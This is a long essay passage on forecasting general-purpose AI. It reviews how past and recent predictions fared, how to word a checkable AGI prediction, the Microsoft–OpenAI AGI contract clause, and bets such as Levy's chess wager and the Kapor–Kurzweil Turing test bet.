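In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with 257 statements about AI made since 1950 and selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which AI was 50% likely if the forecaster gave probabilities. If a forecaster had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

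Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, with 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts predicting that AI was 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that expertise added nothing. They had reason to expect this from research on judgement, because experts learn from prompt feedback, which nobody forecasting human-level AI gets.

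The comparison turned out to be a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public dataset had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong redid the analysis by occupation:

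| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers chose the near range twice as often as other AI researchers, which could mean that they know more or that optimists go into AGI research. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, includes predictions since 2000 from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers.

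AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person. The six oldest all predicted a shorter wait than the median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64, so the earliest forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

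Even the cleaned collection is a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The contractors who compiled it worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had close links to both the futurists and the interviews.

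Forecasts still cluster around twenty years after the corrections, at least among people who work on AI or write about it. But this is weak evidence against today's forecasts, because people who always say "twenty years" will eventually be right, and their habit doesn't help us tell when. People who said 15 to 25 years in 2012 were predicting 2027 to 2037, and many well-informed forecasters now give dates in that range for quite different reasons.

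### Forecasts that were too slow

The clearest recent misses come from the 2022 tournament described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a September 2025 paper on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by then. For four measures of AI progress, it gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

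| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the experts gave the four results together about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. That exaggerates the difference, because the results are not independent. Anyone who underestimated language models would have done badly on all four questions, so the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to what one question would give, a factor of two to four.

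The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their misses on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Forecasters on the LEAP panel made a similar mistake three years later, when they had far more evidence of fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it appeared, but the forecast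 was still about five years too late.

In October 2026, Todd scored his own and other people's predictions. He had joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics with answers a computer can check. Most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

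Todd gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed something between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on where the trend starts. A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, so this extrapolation uses the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, which can. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% at about the start of 2025, and the best score by the end of the year was 40.7%, so the odds had grown 2.2-fold. Another year at that rate gives 60% by the end of 2026. If the trend instead starts from 2%, the best score just before o3, the odds grew 34-fold in the year, and the same method gives 96%. Two careful forecasters could have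 reached these different figures from the same data, and even the lower one is nearly twice Todd's.

The largest error was about when AI would solve famous unsolved math problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve one of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. OpenAI published its AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

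Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Across all the scenario's predictions, however, events have moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

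### A group that did better

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. The respondents were mainly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

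| Measure, end of 2025 | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
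| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks and too high on one. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026, although they made theirs months earlier. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, forecasting half the revenue that companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives $19 billion, which is still less than companies earned.

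Within the group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was too small to mean anything. The results therefore don't show that people with early dates for HLMI understand AI better.

### Promises that came too early

The blogger jessicata collects public predictions about AI each year and grades them when they fall due. Most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which jessicata judged mostly false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The blogger marked this "false in the relevant sense" as of September 2025, though readers argued over whether Amodei meant lines of code, and at which companies. Musk also said in 2025 that an AI smarter than any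 human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", so that prediction falls due this month.

Sceptics have also made accurate forecasts. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on the list he had agreed with Miles Brundage, and jessicata judged him correct.

Todd and jessicata graded different people, which helps explain why Todd found that almost everyone expected too little and jessicata seemingly found the opposite. Jessicata graded people who made striking predictions about the next year, and acknowledges that such people usually expect AI to be impressive by then. Todd mostly graded panels and surveys, whose members answered because they were asked. The same split existed around 1970, when Minsky and Good published early dates while the median computer scientist in the 1972 poll said fifty years.

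Missing by months is also a smaller error than missing by decades. One of jessicata's forecasters gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That was wrong, but OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution only nine months after the deadline, about 27 years before the surveyed researchers' median date. Todd thinks that anyone who heard company leaders say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen would have done pretty well. The rule fits recent claims about what AI can do, but he offers no evidence that it would work for forecasts decades ahead.

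Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd himself wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. This was easy to predict. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The two AI companies' $100 billion of revenue is about a third of 1% of American output, so forecasters could be right about GDP while badly underestimating the industry.

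### From short forecasts to forty years

Recent scores do not yet help to settle the forty-year question, because accuracy over one to three years has so far not been associated with a particular view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100. Those beliefs concerned catastrophes rather than when AGI will arrive, but Epoch AI's comparison of early and late dates for HLMI suggests the same.

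One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil has argued that general-purpose AI is several decades away, but he doesn't expect slow progress on benchmarks, because he doubts that they measure what matters. The scores of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against late forecasts that assumed slow progress, but much weaker evidence against the view that AI will ace every test while most jobs still need people.

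Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce. Some of the best comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire the bomb, even 25 years ahead. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting changes to national borders. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers call the nuclear result surprising because earlier work had suggested that specialists rarely beat well-informed generalists.

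The result shows that expert judgement can be useful 25 years ahead, but it does not transfer easily to AI. The nuclear experts could compare many countries and learn from decades of cases. An expert can also correctly rank North Korea above Switzerland without knowing when North Korea will test a weapon. Forecasters of general-purpose AI have to predict the date of a single event that has never happened before.

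Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), found few lessons in old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The forecasts were often too imprecise to grade, or the facts needed to check them were hard to find, and they rarely included probabilities. Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works were anecdotal, with each side listing the forecasts that suited it. Better experiments would take at least ten years to produce results. Simon's forecast has two of these faults. It gives no test for "any work", and it gives no probability, so nobody can tell whether he was overconfident or thought the odds were 55% and was unlucky.

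The early failures allow a rough check on today's dates. The highest ratio of actual to expected wait in the first table is four so far. A forecaster who now expects general-purpose AI in ten years could be wrong by that factor and still see it arrive within forty. LEAP's experts have a much smaller margin for error. Their median is about 2057, and a wait a third longer than they expect would end after 2066. Even a large margin can be too small. In 1960, Simon could have allowed for a wait twice as long as he expected and still predicted arrival by 2000, and he would have been wrong.

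The tournament's next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. An affirmation would favor the experts' forecast, since they gave it nine times the probability. The result will barely distinguish the two groups if he hasn't affirmed it, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and experts 91%.

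## What makes a far-off prediction checkable

A prediction is checkable if people who disagree about it today would agree, once the date has passed, on whether it came true. Nobody had to define "any work" to judge Herbert Simon's forecast for 1980, because machines fell so far short of it. Wording matters most when the outcome is close, as it could easily be for a forecast about general-purpose AI.

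A checkable prediction needs an event, a date, a judge, a rule about which evidence counts, and a rule for unforeseen cases. Forecasters call these the resolution criteria, and say a question "resolves" when the judge applies them and announces the answer.

Even careful forecasters write predictions that leave questions open. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions made that January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By summer AI had proved dozens of theorems and the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but on a second look the case was more ambiguous. The wording doesn't specify whether a person may choose the problem or write the paper, or whether the journal has to accept it before the year ends. A prediction about the next forty years will leave many more questions like these open.

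### Rewriting a vague sentence

"We will have general-purpose AI in forty years" is easy to agree with because everyone can define the term differently. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a survey in which the organisers of the 2022 tournament tried both a loose and a strict wording. About 61% of experts agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years". Only about 36% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070 when the survey defined it as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or change the economy as deeply. The deadlines differ by two years, which can't explain much of the gap.

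The easiest fix is to replace "in forty years" with "by 31 December 2066". With a fixed date, believers can't push the deadline back each year and sceptics can't claim victory in 2060.

The event is harder to define. The signers might borrow the LEAP panel's standard for non-physical work, including its limit on cost, and require a single AI system to meet it. This would rule out a collection of specialised programs or a system too expensive to use, and it would avoid disputes over physical tasks such as laundry. A sceptic who thinks intelligence needs a body would be making a concession by agreeing to a standard that leaves out physical work.

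LEAP requires this performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, so failure in just one would keep the event from counting as having happened. The signers could instead pick 30 of these occupations at random and require success in at least 27. An AI able to do 95% of all such occupations would have about a 94% chance of passing, while one able to do 80% would have about a 12% chance. Testing more occupations would distinguish these two AIs more reliably, but each would require another expensive trial.

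The signers could agree not to count promotional videos, leaks or the developer's own announcement as evidence. They could instead require a trial in which outsiders set the tasks and graders don't know which work came from the AI. They won't be able to commission work from 2025 professionals in 2060, so they would need to start storing samples now for the graders to compare with the AI's work.

The judges must be people other than the signers, and they must still be available when needed. If three named judges each have an independent 50% chance of being alive and willing to serve in 2066, the chance that all three will be available is only one in eight, so the agreement needs a way to replace them.

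Some cases will fit none of these rules. A government might ban the trial, or a developer might keep the system secret. The signers can't list every possibility, but they can say who decides and what happens if nobody does. The sentence might end up like this:

> By 31 December 2066, a single AI system will have passed a blind trial in at least 27 of 30 mainly non-physical occupations, drawn by lot from the attached list. To pass in an occupation, its work on 90% of the non-physical tasks must be at least as good as the stored work of 90th-percentile professionals from 2025, and cost no more than five times as much. People independent of the developer must run the trial. Each of the two signers appoints one judge, those two judges appoint a third, and the three rule by majority. The remaining judges fill any vacancy. If no trial is possible, the judges decide whether a system that existed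 by the deadline would probably have passed. If they have not ruled by the end of 2067 that the prediction came true, it counts as false.

The last sentence favours the sceptic, since silence counts as a no. A believer might ask for something in return, such as a lower pass mark. Each signer can then write down a probability for the same event, and if one says 60% and another says 10%, they will know what they disagree about.

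### Tests, output, a person or a vote

Few forecasters would organise thirty blind trials. Most choose a cheaper way of deciding, and the choice can change the forecast more than decades of evidence would. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and its follow-up survey gave these answers:

| What decides | Median chance by 2070 |
|---|---|
| One system passes a fixed set of four tests | Over 50% |
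| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 42% |
| AI can cheaply replace all human labour, or changes the economy as deeply | 13% |
| World output in a year is more than 15% above any earlier year's | 3.8% |

The 42% assumes that the probability rises evenly between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100. About thirty superforecasters answered each of the first two questions and 78 answered the others, but the difference between the groups is probably too small to explain a range from over 50% to under 4%. Some answers also conflict. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters gave the jump in output a 3.8% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, although a later deadline can't make it less likely.

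A fixed set of tests is attractive because anyone can check the score. Metaculus has a question on "weakly general" AI that requires one system to pass four tests. The system must pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize and get 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Critics have objected that passing these tests doesn't imply that a system can do anything else. Requiring one system to pass all four is meant to answer that objection, but a developer could still train a system for just those tasks.

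A system that most people would call general can also fail the tests. Blockchain News (2026) covers a February post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, judged that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. Metaculus still had the question open in mid-2026, with a median date of September 2027, although an OpenAI model had by then settled a well-known conjecture in geometry. Few people on either side of the argument about AGI care whether a system that good at mathematics can finish a game from 1984.

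A prediction tied to a specific test can also become hard to settle if the test is discontinued. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The weak AGI question avoids part of this problem by requiring only a test of the same type, but someone then has to decide which tests count as the same type.

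Metaculus's stronger question, the one with the model Ferrari, has changed too. An older copy on Manifold requires at least 75% on every subject in a 57-subject set of exam questions, and 90% on average. The March 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average. A system that scored 95% on 56 subjects and zero on the other would average about 93%. It would fail the old exam requirement but meet the new one, even though a test of generality ought to catch a score of zero in any subject.

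Even the strong question relies on human judgement. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a conversation test was well designed, and a three-person committee can settle the whole question by vote. "Passing" such a test also has no standard meaning. Another Metaculus question counts an AI as passing if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five participants, half the judges need only rate the AI more human than one of them. If the AI were indistinguishable from a person, about five judges in six would rate it more human than at least one participant. However, a judge could identify even a very capable AI by asking for something its developer forbids.

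Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that settles the strong question to be AGI. The market had only seven traders, so the number means little, but the worry is reasonable.

World output seems closer to what matters. The 15% rule is also well drafted in that it compares each year with the highest earlier year. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a disaster and recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 19% without meeting the rule.

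But output could reach the threshold long after general-purpose AI arrived, or never reach it. Factories take time to build, and statisticians need months to add up a year's production. If AI made legal advice almost free, the measured value of legal services might fall. The 35 people who answered a related question on Metaculus expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, and gave only a one in four chance that growth would exceed 11.6%. If they are right, someone using the 15% rule would probably conclude throughout those five years that AGI had not arrived.

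Asking a named person to judge avoids these proxies. Nick Bostrom has spent decades thinking about machine intelligence, and can notice when a system passes every test without being general. But the question then depends on Bostrom's standard, which may change, and on his willingness to announce a verdict. The tournament's forecasts ran to 2100, when Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be 127. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that he would affirm AGI by then, so they were presumably forecasting the arrival of AGI, with little thought to whether he would be alive and willing to affirm it.

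A panel can replace its members and doesn't depend on one person's health or pride. The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panellists a written definition of AGI, which leaves less to personal taste, but each member still has to judge whether AI outperforms a strong professional in occupations the member may know nothing about. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year survey running through 2028, so someone will have to reconvene the panel if AGI arrives in 2050, the experts' median date.

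### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

When a vote settles the question, forecasters are predicting how people will vote rather than what AI will be able to do, and in 2025 the institute itself confused the two. LEAP's first survey described three versions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

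After the results came out in November, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario was already close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress had no option to choose. The critic also said the label "slow" might encourage people to think of such progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covered people who expected less than the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer. The instructions had also warned panellists that they might disagree with the labels. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

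The reply addresses the complaint that sceptics had no valid answer to choose. It doesn't help readers learn what sceptics believe, because someone who expects no further progress in AI would choose the same option as someone who expects everything in the slow scenario to happen.

The author accepted that the published results should have included the words "best match". The critic then noticed a more serious mistake. The institute had reported a predicted 23% share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote isn't giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The author at first defended the wording, and explained that predicting a later vote lets organisers reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer.

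That is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. Suppose p is the chance that rapid progress really happens, a is the share of panellists who would recognise it if it did, and b is the share who would choose "rapid" even if it didn't:

expected share of votes = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 90% and b is 10%, an expected share of 23% implies that p is about 16%. If a is 60% and b is zero, the same share implies that p is about 38%. Nobody can calculate the probability from the expected share without knowing how panellists expected each other to vote.

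It's unclear whether everyone gave an expected share. The critic imagined someone who saw a 51% chance of a technological upheaval that every panellist would call rapid, and a 49% chance of no progress. That person could answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share.

The blogger titotal took up the argument, and by early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The organisers were forecasting specialists who had written the question themselves and had no obvious reason to distort the answer, but it took outside readers to notice that the published sentence answered a different question.

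### A contract that depended on AGI

Forecasters lose little when a question turns out to be ambiguous, but OpenAI and Microsoft had much more at stake. For several years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That captures what many people mean by the term, but a court would struggle to apply it. "Most" could refer to hours worked or wages paid, and the definition doesn't specify which humans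 the system must outperform.

A 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported on in December 2024, defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "economically valuable work", though deciding what a system *could* earn still takes a forecast. The bigger problem is that profit doesn't measure generality, since a very popular product with narrow abilities might earn $100 billion and OpenAI might earn nothing from a general system if it gave the system away. The definition made more sense as a commercial term, because it protected the investors' return regardless of what the system could do.

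In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so that part of the deal now depended on a date instead of the arrival of AGI.

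Neither company published the panel's criteria or its members. OpenAI declined to explain how the panel would be chosen, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, and Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also put off defining OpenAI's next goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

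Choosing a judge without agreeing on criteria only postpones the argument. Unless the private contract was much clearer than the announcement, the experts would have had to decide what AGI meant after OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI, when everyone knew which company would gain from each answer.

The panel apparently never had to rule. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft therefore no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to work out what it is owed (Quartz, 2026), and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Quartz gives the rate as 20% of revenue, and GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI will stop paying after $190 billion of revenue or at the end of 2030,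 whichever comes first.

The two companies had expensive lawyers and better information about the technology than almost anyone, yet they ended up replacing the event with a date and a sum of money. That suits business partners, who mainly want to know who pays whom, but it doesn't help people arguing about when general-purpose AI will arrive, because they disagree about the event itself.

### Claims that AGI is already here

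If AGI is loosely defined, people can keep arguing about whether it has arrived even after it has. In 2026 the *Nature* piece declared that AGI had arrived, LEAP's experts still thought it was decades away, and Gary Marcus said that even the Riemann proof did not amount to AGI.

These people had access to much the same AI systems. Some of their disagreement is about what the systems can do, but much of it is about what counts as AGI. Someone who predicted in 1986 that AGI would arrive within forty years could now cite *Nature* and claim to have been right, while a sceptic from the same year could cite Marcus. More research on current models won't settle which of them was right.

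One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to drop the disputed word and ask both sides what they expect to see. If they give similar odds that AI will be able to do an accountant's whole job by 2030, they disagree mainly about a label. If their odds differ, they disagree about the world, and they can write down their predictions and check them. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition. Better wording won't make them agree, but it can stop them from arguing about labels.

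### Easy to judge or worth judging

The easiest questions to judge often matter least. Before GPT-5 came out, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that the model was AGI within 30 days of its release. OpenAI didn't, so the answer was no. That result is hard to dispute, but it mostly reflects how OpenAI publicized the model. At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived. One commenter refused to bet on those terms because they thought such experts were biased.

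A criterion can fail because the judges can't reach a clear answer, or because they reach a clear answer about the wrong thing. Suppose a benchmark has a 2% chance of leaving the judges without a clear answer and a 30% chance of measuring the wrong thing. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.70, so it has about a 31% chance of failing. A trial of real work might have a 15% chance of leaving the judges without a clear answer but only a 5% chance of measuring the wrong thing, which gives it about a 19% chance of failing. These figures are invented, and the benchmark would probably be the better criterion for a forecast about next year's benchmark scores. Over forty years the risk of measuring the wrong thing grows, because nobody knows which tests machines will learn to pass without the abilities those tests were meant to reveal.

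The right criterion also depends on who is arguing. Ege Erdil doubts that benchmarks measure what matters. If he and an optimist both gave AI a 90% chance of reaching some benchmark score, reaching it wouldn't help them decide which of them was right. They would learn more by asking whether companies can leave whole jobs to AI, even if that question is less clear-cut and they had to pay someone to judge it.

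Signers can limit the cost of a blind trial by agreeing to run it only after a system has passed several cheap benchmarks. They might also agree that whoever demands the trial pays for it if the system fails. To make one badly worded item less likely to decide the result, they can list varied tasks and set how many the AI must complete, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did.

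## Bets on AI and what they settled

Once two people have agreed what would settle their disagreement, they can put money on it. The odds they accept reveal something about how sure each of them is. Someone who risks an amount L to win an amount W gains on average only if their chance of winning is greater than:

L / (L + W)

A person who risks $3 to win $1 should be more than 75% sure, and may be far surer, because odds set only a lower limit on a bettor's confidence. If a believer gives general-purpose AI by 2066 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, they can trade a promise of $1 if it arrives by then at any price between 10 and 60 cents. The believer might pay the sceptic 35 cents for that promise, and each would expect to gain 25 cents.

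A stake also gives people a reason to avoid careless claims. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the betting site Long Bets, argues in *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) that public wagers sharpen people's reasoning and deter anyone who is only half convinced. His evidence is a collection of stories about scientists, many of whom bet too little to care about losing the money. The physicist Pierre Hohenberg recalled that when employees at Bell Labs bet on research results, the stakes were "primarily symbolic" and the real prize was prestige.

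Bets also leave a record, as long as someone looks after it. Bell Labs staff wrote their bets in a book for several decades, but the book disappeared in 1990 and nobody had copied it.

### Levy's ten years

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, agreed to take half of McCarthy's side, according to Levy's account in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

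The terms of Levy's bet needed almost no drafting, because both sides accept the result of a chess match. Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, by which time programs had become good enough. In 1978 he won the bet by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes.

Levy had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right about that too. The program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, some sixteen months after the longer bet would have ended. This was twenty-one years after McCarthy bet that a program would beat Levy within ten.

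The bet showed that McCarthy had been too optimistic about the 1970s, but it was a poor test of Levy's reason for doubting him, that computer chess lacked new ideas. Programs kept improving largely because faster machines could search more positions. McCarthy would have won a bet with a 25-year deadline, and anyone who took Levy's 1978 victory as a sign that computers would never master chess was wrong.

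### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges chat by text with people and a computer and try to tell which is the computer. It was the first wager on Long Bets, which lists the stakes as $20,000 (*Bet 1*, 2002), apparently $10,000 from each man. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

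Alan Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own procedure, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out:

1. Kapor and Kurzweil, or their substitutes, choose a third person to join them on a committee. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer and must be strangers to the judges.
2. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece. The three judges therefore spend 24 hours on interviews between them.
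3. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two of the foils.

The computer has to pass both the labelling and the ranking. If either bettor is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, appoints someone to represent his views as he set them out in 2002.

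One gap in the rules could decide the bet. A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would fail some trials by chance, because, ties aside, it would finish in the top half of the ranking only half the time. With an even chance of passing each trial, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least one of three, a 50% chance of passing at least two, and a 13% chance of passing all three. The committee can fill this gap, and it would be better to do so before a session than after.

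In 2014 the organisers of a much shorter contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but he disagreed and posted a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The claims have since become much less dubious. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. People chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, people picked GPT-5 with the same instruction 59% of the time.

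Kapor and Kurzweil's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the conversations in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute experiment, and their committee would probably choose more demanding judges. If a judge has a 10% chance in every quarter of an hour of noticing something that gives the computer away, the computer gets through fifteen minutes 90% of the time but through two hours only 43% of the time. Its chance of fooling at least two of three judges falls from 97% to 40%. The real drop may be smaller, because Jones and Bergen found no sign in the fifteen-minute experiment that people who exchanged more messages did better. But they didn't test experts, and Marcus points out in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a computer that fools many ordinary people won't necessarily fool a trained judge.

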